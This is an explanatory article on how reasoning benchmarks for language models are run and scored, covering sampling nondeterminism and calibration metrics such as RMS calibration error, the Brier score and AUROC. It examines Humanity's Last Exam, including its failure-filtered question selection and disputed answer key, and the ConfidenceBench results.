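# Measuring calibration, robustness, consistency and coverage in language model reasoning

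## What a reasoning benchmark measures and what accuracy leaves out

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Reasoning benchmarks use questions that take several steps to answer, such as competition mathematics problems, science problems or programming tasks. Their designers mostly choose questions whose answers a computer can check, because marking thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive. The usual result is one number, the share of questions the model answered correctly.

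Leaderboards rank models by accuracy, and companies use it to decide which model to buy or deploy. An accuracy score depends on many choices that are rarely reported with it. It also does not measure whether the model's confidence was warranted, whether its answers would stay the same if the questions were reworded, or whether it would do as well, or better, on another try.

### The parts of a protocol

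A protocol specifies a test's questions, prompt, model settings, number of runs, grading rule and scoring formula. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, shows how much detail a protocol needs.

A reasoning benchmark starts with a set of questions and reference answers, which a grader uses to mark the model's responses. When the set is small, each question has a large effect on the score. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for models, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three percentage points. A model's training text may include public questions and their answers, so some testers keep their questions private.

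The prompt is the question plus any instructions given to the model. Artificial Analysis gives instructions but no worked examples. Prompts for chat models also normally use a template, a set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) posed mathematics questions with the template and a mathematical instruction, with the template alone, and with neither. Accuracy was lower with neither, and the drop was largest for models trained to follow instructions.

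Accuracy also depends on the sampling settings. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. Artificial Analysis uses temperature 0.6 for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and zero for other models, unless the developer recommends something else. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature between 0 and 1, accuracy changed by as much as 15 points. They also found that the settings behind published AIME scores ranged from a single run at temperature zero to an average of 64 runs at 0.6.

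Many reasoning models also have a setting for how much reasoning they do. OpenAI's developer guide lists seven levels of effort, from "none" to "max", and the available levels and the default vary by model. A score reported without the effort level is therefore incomplete. Reasoning also counts towards the output limit. If a model reaches that limit, its response breaks off, sometimes before any visible answer, and is scored as a failure that may have had little to do with the model's reasoning. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting.

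Software then has to find the final answer in the response and check it. "0.5", "1/2" and "one half" are the same number, but a program that compares only the text will reject two of them. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend software that recognises equivalent expressions. They also ran two models through two popular evaluation packages, using the same hardware, settings and random seeds. One model's score was identical in both, and the other's differed by 4.5 points. Such packages differ in their prompt templates as well as in how they extract answers, so extraction may account for only part of the gap.

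A rule or another model then grades the answers. A rule can compare two numbers or run a program against its tests, while free-text answers usually need a second language model as a judge. Artificial Analysis combines the two for its data-analysis test. A judge model marks every answer under written conventions (12.84% and 0.1284 count as the same value, but a correct value is marked wrong if it isn't in the requested form), and a numerical check can then overturn a fail but not a pass. Scores depend partly on the grader. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models that August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

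Averaging comes last. A run is one independent attempt by a model at one question, and accuracy is the probability that a single run is correct, averaged over questions. Many papers write it as pass@1. When every question gets the same number of runs, the estimate is:

accuracy = correct runs ÷ (number of questions × runs per question)

If a model answers 40 questions five times each and gets 120 of the 200 runs right, its accuracy is 60%. Artificial Analysis runs a 1,000-question test once and a 40-question science test five times, which is sensible because chance affects the score more on a small test. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks at least ten times and reporting the spread along with the mean. Repeated runs reduce the effect of random variation in the model's answers to each question, but they cannot show how the model would have done on other questions.

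### Why the same model gives different answers

Sampling is the obvious source of variation. At temperatures above zero, the software draws tokens at random, and one different token early on can change all the reasoning that follows. A tester who controls the software can repeat the same draws by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, but the result still reflects only one of many possible series of draws. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy on the 30-problem AIME vary by up to 15 points across 20 seeds.

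Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation, because of the way computers round numbers. Many people assume that it does, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists evaluation set-ups, grading by models and software regression tests among the practices that rely on this assumption.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the sum, because the computer rounds each result. If it keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, keep more digits, but they perform enormous numbers of additions, and the order still affects the last digits.

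Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, shows that the order of addition changes between identical requests mainly because the batch size changes. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software picks an order of addition to suit the size of the batch, so a busy server and a quiet one can round the same request differently. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, pointed to parallel threads on the chip, which may finish in a different order each time. The post quotes that explanation and shows that it misses the main cause, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same GPU, gives exactly the same result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed does not help because the seed controls the random draws and does not affect the arithmetic.

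A change in the last digits matters only where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one response, but in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A long chain of reasoning contains many near-ties, and a different choice at any one of them changes the text on which every later token depends.

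To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. That software was slower; in a separate trial, an improved version of it took 42 seconds on a job that the standard version finished in 26.

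Such differences affect benchmark scores. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, AIME accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine points across these combinations in a common 16-bit number format, and zero in a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits. This is an extreme case, with a short test and a model that produces long chains of reasoning. On a 500-problem mathematics test, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

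People who use a model through an online service can seldom control any of this. Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) note in *ReasonBENCH* that most providers either offer no seed or do not guarantee the same output after changes to their own systems. They ran each configuration 30 times, and in a representative subset the scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. A single run at temperature zero is therefore still affected by chance, and the tester cannot tell from it by how much. For most purposes, it is better to do what Yuan and colleagues recommend to anyone with enough computing power, which is to sample above temperature zero, run the test several times, and report the mean with error bars.

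### Four properties beyond accuracy

Suppose two models both average 50% accuracy over repeated runs of a ten-question test. One always solves the same five questions and never solves the others, while the second has an even chance of solving each question on every run. Users could learn to avoid the first model's failures, but they couldn't predict the second's. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the same problem affects tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, because accuracy alone cannot distinguish predictable failure from random failure at the same rate. Measuring calibration, robustness, consistency and coverage provides some of the information that accuracy leaves out.

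**Calibration** is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A builder who is "90% sure" that a wall carries no load should be wrong about one such wall in ten. If he is wrong about four, his customers will knock down walls they should have left standing. Calibration tests collect the model's stated confidence, its own estimate of the probability that it is right, with each answer and compare these figures with the results (the formulas are given with Humanity's Last Exam, below). They are meant to expose unwarranted confidence. A model that gives 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help anyone decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, which means that confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

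**Robustness** is how well accuracy holds up when the input changes in ways that should not make the problem harder. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" where another would write "cancel my subscription". An assistant that handles only one of these phrasings has learned only part of the task. In a reasoning test, the change might be a new name, a reworded sentence or an irrelevant remark, and a drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on particular wording or can be distracted. Adversarial robustness is the stricter case, in which someone deliberately searches for or selects changes that cause errors.

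**Consistency** means answering the same question correctly on every one of several runs, and is usually written pass^k for k runs. An office that has a model total its expenses each month needs the right total every month. If the model is right only nine months in ten, someone has to check every total. Artificial Analysis makes the same argument for its data-analysis test, where the headline score counts only the questions a model answers correctly on all five attempts. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more loosely to mean that an agent behaves the same way each time, so an agent that always fails counts as consistent. Below, consistency requires correct answers.

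**Coverage**, written pass@k, measures whether a model succeeds on at least one of k attempts. For example, a programmer can ask a model for ten different fixes to a bug and run the tests on each. If only the tenth works, the programmer still has a working fix. A single attempt would probably have failed, and the model's accuracy would be low. Coverage is most useful when something can identify the right answer, as the programmer's tests do. Without such a check, a user with ten conflicting answers may be no better off than with one.

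Accuracy, consistency and coverage can all be measured from the same set of repeated runs. Measuring calibration also requires the model to output its confidence. Measuring robustness requires new versions of the questions, and whoever writes them has to make sure they are no harder than the originals.

### Four meanings of "coverage"

The word "coverage" can be confusing because several research communities use it for different quantities. Researchers who study repeated sampling use it in the sense above. In selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, it means the share of questions a system answers. Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, produces a set of candidate answers instead of a single one, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the right answer. Benchmark designers use the word more loosely, for the range of tasks a test includes.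 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, lists "breadth of coverage" among the factors it considers when choosing which benchmarks to support.

| What "coverage" can mean | Term used below |
|---|---|
| Probability that at least one of k runs on a question is correct, averaged over questions | Coverage (pass@k) |
| Share of questions a model answers and does not decline | Answer rate |
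| Probability that a set of candidate answers contains the right one | Prediction-set coverage |
| How much of the intended range of tasks a test samples | Task coverage |

Confusing the different meanings of coverage can reverse the interpretation of a result. "90% coverage" might describe a model that solves 90% of problems when given enough attempts, or one that answers 90% of questions and gets most of them wrong. Pass@k coverage is more similar to prediction-set coverage, since repeated runs also produce a set of candidate answers. But a conformal method adjusts the size of its set to reach a probability chosen in advance, whereas a pass@k test fixes the number of runs and measures how often at least one succeeds.

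### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these measures compare the model's answer with a reference answer, and some reference answers are wrong. If five in a hundred are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 95%. It also looks overconfident, because it gave high confidence to five answers that were marked wrong. It looks inconsistent too, because those five questions are marked wrong on every run. Rewording a question doesn't correct its reference answer, so the new versions are misgraded as well. Wrong reference answers can also inflate coverage, because a weak model that makes more attempts is more likely to match one by accident and get credit for a false answer.

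Repeated runs do not remove errors in the answer key, because those errors are the same in every run. They matter most for strong models, which have few real failures left, so faulty keys may account for much of their remaining measured error. The remedy is to have people recheck the questions, starting with those where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key.

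## Humanity's Last Exam: does stated confidence match accuracy?

In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. They wanted a harder test because leading models were scoring above 90% on popular older ones. They published a calibration error beside each accuracy score. The first calibration errors were very high, and the makers concluded that models fail to recognise when a question is beyond them.

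Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how they built the exam. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, and the rest range from chemistry to classics. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the others need a short exact answer.

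Before anyone could submit a question, software tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve their questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers picked the final set. The organisers keep another set private to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public questions.

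### From answers to a calibration error

Testers instruct the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini in the published results, marks the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, and extracts the confidence figure. Testers instruct this second model to record 100% if the response contains no figure.

The scoring software sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins. For each bin, it compares the average confidence with the accuracy. A reliability diagram plots these values, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model lie below it.

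To turn the diagram into one number, researchers most often use the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |c_b − a_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, c_b is the average confidence in the bin and a_b is its accuracy. HLE uses the root-mean-square (RMS) version, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

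RMS calibration error = √[Σ (n_b ÷ N) × (c_b − a_b)²]

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it gives large gaps more weight than expected calibration error (ECE) does. If half of a model's answers are perfectly calibrated and the other half have a gap of 80 points, the ECE is 40 points and the RMS error is about 57, so an ECE from one paper can't be compared with an RMS error from another.

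The size of the bins also affects the result. ECE calculations commonly use 10 or 15 bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, but HLE's software puts about the same number of answers in each bin. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a corrected version of the exam, lists the official settings as p = 2 and β = 100. Setting p to 2 means that the software squares the gaps. The paper describes β as a smoothing parameter, but in practice it is the target number of answers per bin, so the full exam has 25 bins.

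Large bins can hide calibration errors. For example, a model might give 50 answers with 80% confidence and get them all right, then give 50 with 100% confidence and get 40 right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so a single bin gives an error of zero, but putting each group in its own bin gives an error of 20 points. This can also happen when testers report results by subject, since engineering, for example, has only about 100 questions, enough for one bin.

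Small bins have the opposite problem, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives 50% for every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but a bin of 100 answers will rarely contain exactly 50 right ones. The formula would typically give an error of about 5 points, or about 16 with ten answers per bin. Effects of this size hardly matter when the error is 80 points, but they could change which of two well-calibrated models ranks higher.

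The rule for missing confidence figures can matter more. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions. A refusal normally contains no confidence figure, so a judge following the published instructions would record it as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. If every other answer were perfectly calibrated and the refusals had bins to themselves, the ECE would be 9 points but the RMS error would be 30. Testers who report calibration should therefore score refusals separately.

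### Why the error can fall while confidence stays the same

A model that gives 90% confidence on every question but is right 10% of the time would have a calibration error of 80 points. If a later version is right 50% of the time and still gives 90% on every question, the error halves to 40 points, but the model's stated confidence still doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

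Adding a model's published RMS calibration error to its accuracy gives an approximate upper limit on its average confidence. This works because the RMS error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, since gaps between confidence and accuracy in different bins can cancel when averaged. In the table below, the first eight rows use the results of Phan and colleagues, and the last four use Scale AI's figures from May 2026, as listed in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

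| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (points) | Upper limit on average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | 93 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5 | 73 | 82 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8 | 75 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
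| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |

The first five models, which date from the exam's release, all scored below 10% and had calibration errors above 70 points, which is possible only if they gave most of their wrong answers with high confidence. GPT-5's error was 39 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy was only 23 points higher, so it must have given lower confidence. The two later Gemini models are closer to the imaginary model that always gives 90% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error was 21 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its accuracy was 25 points higher, so it may have been just as confident.

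Comparisons between models with similar accuracy avoid this problem. On Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 21.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 72 points. The next model had 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34 points. Scale gave them the same rank because the margins of error on their accuracy overlapped. But the second model's average confidence can't have been much above 54%, so its stated confidence would have misled a user far less.

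The gap between stated confidence and accuracy persisted among stronger models. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* in late 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. The second-place model was less accurate, at 46.5%, but better calibrated, with an error of 20 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was just behind it in third place, with an error of 51 points. Scale ranks models by accuracy, although it describes calibration error as an important metric.

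### Do models fail to recognise their limits?

When the exam came out, its makers, Phan and colleagues, took the high calibration errors as evidence that models fail to recognise when questions exceed their capabilities. Scale Labs goes further and calls errors above 80 points, paired with accuracy below 10%, "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination in all measured models". Confabulation here means presenting a false answer as fact.

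The errors show that nobody should have taken these models' confidence figures at face value on questions like these. The models may still have had information about which answers were wrong, because calibration error does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on 10% of questions, and gives 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, has an RMS error of about 81 points, as bad as o1's. Its confidence is far too high, but its discrimination is perfect, so a user who accepted only the answers at 95% would never be misled. Anyone with some past results could also correct the figures.

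Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions by a procedure that would make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident, yet its inference also assumes that those questions give a fair picture of a model's confidence.

#### The effect of keeping only failures

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions. If a tester then makes an exam from only the 200 questions it got wrong, the model has an accuracy of zero and a calibration error of 80 percentage points on that exam.

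HLE's filter worked in much the same way for the models used in it. GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already failed nearly all of the questions, and Phan and colleagues attribute the few correct answers in the final test to random variation and lucky guesses. They acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design, but argue that a model's stated confidence should still fall to reflect its uncertainty on such hard questions.

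How fair it is to expect low confidence on a hard question depends on whether the difficulty is visible. A model could reasonably be expected to give low confidence on a question about the bones of a hummingbird's tail, because the subject is plainly obscure. But a mathematics problem with a hidden trap may look just like one the model would solve, and nothing in its wording shows that it passed the filter because several models got it wrong.

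The published numbers put only loose limits on the size of the effect. GPT-4o failed nearly all of the 13,000 attempts that passed the filter, so its accuracy on all 70,000 was at most about 81%. If it had given 90% confidence on every attempt, its calibration error would have been at least 9 points, compared with 89 on the final exam. The error for the whole pool could be almost anywhere between those two figures, depending on how many of the rejected questions GPT-4o itself answered correctly. The effect could be measured with confidence figures for all the attempts, including the rejected ones.

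The filter should affect later models less, since they weren't used in it, but it will still affect them to the extent that they make the same mistakes as older ones. The exam's makers have also continued to select for difficulty. According to Scale Labs, in September 2026 they replaced some easy questions in an updated version of the exam with harder ones from their reserve. If they used recent models' results to judge which questions were easy, the newer models now face the same bias as the original ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also selected questions based on model failures, looking for simple ones that leading models surprisingly get wrong.

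#### Confident answers marked wrong

The filter also lets through questions with wrong reference answers. If 50 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong reference answer and models can solve 90% of all the questions, the models fail 95 of the 950 sound questions, and those 95 pass the filter. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions pass too, because a model that solves one correctly does not match the reference answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% of submissions to about a third of the questions that pass. Human reviewers could have removed such questions, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

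FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, audited the biology and chemistry questions in 2025. It used human reviewers and AI-assisted analysis to compare the answers with published literature. It judged the answers to about 29% of the questions incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

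In reply, Phan and colleagues dispute FutureHouse's method more than the existence of errors. They had several experts review each question in their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, and the experts disagreed with the reference answer in about 18% of cases. Counting a question as faulty if even one reviewer objected would have raised this to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an essential fact or a decades-old paper that the others had missed. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not find, and the correct answer to some multiple-choice questions is meant to be the most plausible option rather than a provable one.

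These are good reasons not to let one objection decide. They also make the exam a less certain test of calibration, because a model can't know about an unpublished experiment and may be rightly confident in what the literature supports. For the public set as a whole, the makers' final audit of 200 questions found a disagreement rate of 15.4%, which they consider normal for a well-known benchmark. The question authors helped resolve the disputes, which may have lowered the rate. If 15.4% of the reference answers are wrong, a flawless model that always states 100% confidence will have a calibration error of about 15 points.

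Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba tried to measure how much such errors matter. They had outside experts check each question and answer, ran several models eight times on each question to find suspicious disagreements, and left the final decision to their own experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which is not used in grading, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of the exam was wrong.

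They then tested leading models on the text-only questions, with five runs per question. On the questions whose problem or answer they had changed, the corrections raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 14% to 52% and lowered its calibration error from 63 points to 28. On all the text-only questions, its accuracy rose from 33% to 43% and its error fell from 45 points to 36. The error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, as expected if the model's confidence had hardly changed and more of its confident answers now counted as correct. Across the seven models with published results, correcting the questions lowered the error on the full set by 7 to 10 points. Errors of 32 to 63 points remained, so faulty questions account for only part of the overconfidence that HLE measures.

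The corrections are open to dispute. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the second model accepts the drafts if both are the same model. The original answer was "slightly less than always", because different operations on the chip produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is right in theory, but the original answer described a real effect of rounding. Models also helped to find errors and propose repairs. If that led the experts to favour answers that models tend to give, accuracy and calibration would both have improved more than they should. Alibaba develops some of the models in the test, though its Qwen3-Max gained no more than the others.

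### Newer versions of the exam

The makers have responded with two revised versions. HLE-Rolling is a version they update as people report errors and contribute new questions. HLE-Diamond, released in September 2026, is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis, half of these test reasoning and half test knowledge. This division is useful because a model may be well calibrated about facts but badly calibrated about its own deductions.

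The results published so far for HLE-Diamond mostly cover accuracy. Artificial Analysis uses the official prompt, so it collects a confidence figure with every answer, but it reports only the share of correct answers. Scale Labs also reported only accuracy in its October 2026 overview, which placed Gemini 4 Argon third with 53.2%. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached about 80%.

At that level the RMS error becomes much harder to interpret. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives 100% confidence on every question has an error of 20 points. That equals the lowest error on the original exam's late-2026 leaderboard, yet the model's confidence has no discrimination, since it is the same for right and wrong answers. Testers could use the confidence figures they already collect to publish reliability diagrams and a measure of discrimination alongside the error. They could also use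 the Brier score, which compares confidence with the outcome on each question and so needs no bins.

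## ConfidenceBench: scoring confidence question by question

A model that is right 70% of the time can bring its expected calibration error to zero by stating 70% confidence every time. This can distort rankings. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small test from a weekly online project, GPT-4o ranked as the best-calibrated model by this measure because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy. ConfidenceBench, released in July 2026, avoids the problem by using the Brier score.

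### How the Brier score works

Meteorologists had argued for more than fifty years about how to judge a forecast when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. For a language model, the formula is:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

N is the number of answers, p_i is the confidence stated with answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that states 50% every time always scores 0.25.

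Honest confidence gives the best expected score. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected squared error is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected difference of 0.42 if it reports 70% confidence, but it can reduce this to 0.30 by reporting 100%.

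The Brier score also splits into three parts. Putting answers with the same stated confidence into groups gives:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

calibration term = Σ (n_g ÷ N) × (c_g − a_g)²
resolution = Σ (n_g ÷ N) × (a_g − a)²
uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, c_g is their stated confidence, a_g is their accuracy and a is the model's overall accuracy. The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error from Humanity's Last Exam, with these groups as the bins. Resolution is higher when accuracy varies more between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when that accuracy is 50%.

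The model whose stated confidence is always 70% has a calibration term of zero, but its resolution is also zero, so it scores 0.21. Suppose another model is also right 70% of the time, but its stated confidence is 90% on half its answers and 50% on the rest, and it is right at exactly those rates. Its calibration term is also zero, but its resolution is 0.04, so it scores 0.17.

### Measuring discrimination with AUROC

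AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model gives three right answers, at 90%, 80% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones, at 70% and 40%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 60% against 70%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The Brier score is 0.172. If the model had stated 60% every time, all six pairs would be ties, giving an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. Halving the original confidences would keep their order, so the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but the Brier score would rise to 0.263.

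The two measures can therefore give very different impressions of the same model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve, state a probability for each, and then try to prove or disprove them. It resolved nine of the 87 that were well posed and still open, or about 10%, while its average stated probability was 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by saying 50% every time, but its AUROC was 0.714. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

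A mathematician could have used the ranking to decide what to try first, but anyone who took the confidence figures literally would have expected about 54 solutions. The published results for each confidence band give a calibration term of about 0.27, an uncertainty of 0.09 and a resolution of 0.01, so most of the bad score comes from miscalibration. The AUROC is imprecise because it is based on nine successes, several of which shared a method of proof.

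### The questions and the scoring

ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, keep them private. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning: where is a marble after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table?
- High-precision mathematics: take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round the result. (The answer is 85.)
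- Word lookup: what is the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book?
- Unknowable: what colour was a certain street kiosk in Madrid on a certain day?

The first author wrote all the questions without help from a language model. The categories are meant to produce different kinds of error. A model can make a mistake at one step of a long calculation, but it can only guess the fifth word of a book it hasn't memorised.

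The researchers ran 15 models three times each at temperature 1.0. In the prompt, they asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options.

If a model refuses or gives an answer that software can't read, the scoring rule substitutes a random answer at 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would improve the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. A refusal therefore has an average squared error of 0.1875, whereas Humanity's Last Exam would record it as a wrong answer at 100% confidence, with a squared error of 1. The choice matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time. Most refusals were on word-lookup questions, largely because models declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so refusals reflect the developers' policies as well as the models' uncertainty.

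### The results

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. The table shows these models and some of the others. Its last column gives the score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Expected calibration error (points) | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
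|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 6.9 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 | 8.6 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5 | 5.3 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6 | 6.7 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8 | 7.6 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9 | 7.8 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5 | 14.1 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 11.0 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
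| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3 | 12.4 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 19.8 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 18.8 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8 | 16.9 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 34.4 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the scores with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25%. The last five models in the table did worse than that, although they answered far more questions correctly than a guesser would. But this baseline is easier to reach for a guesser, who is wrong three times in four and can say so, than for a model that is right 60% of the time. Constant confidence at the model's own accuracy is a fairer comparison. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the constant, Gemini 2.5 Pro about equalled it, and only Flash-Lite did much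 worse.

Of the two leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on constant confidence by more than 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 28%, so much of Gemini's good score came from its accuracy. Forecasters call this percentage improvement the Brier skill score. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower calibration error than Claude Opus 4.5 but a worse Brier score, even though their accuracy differed by less than four points.

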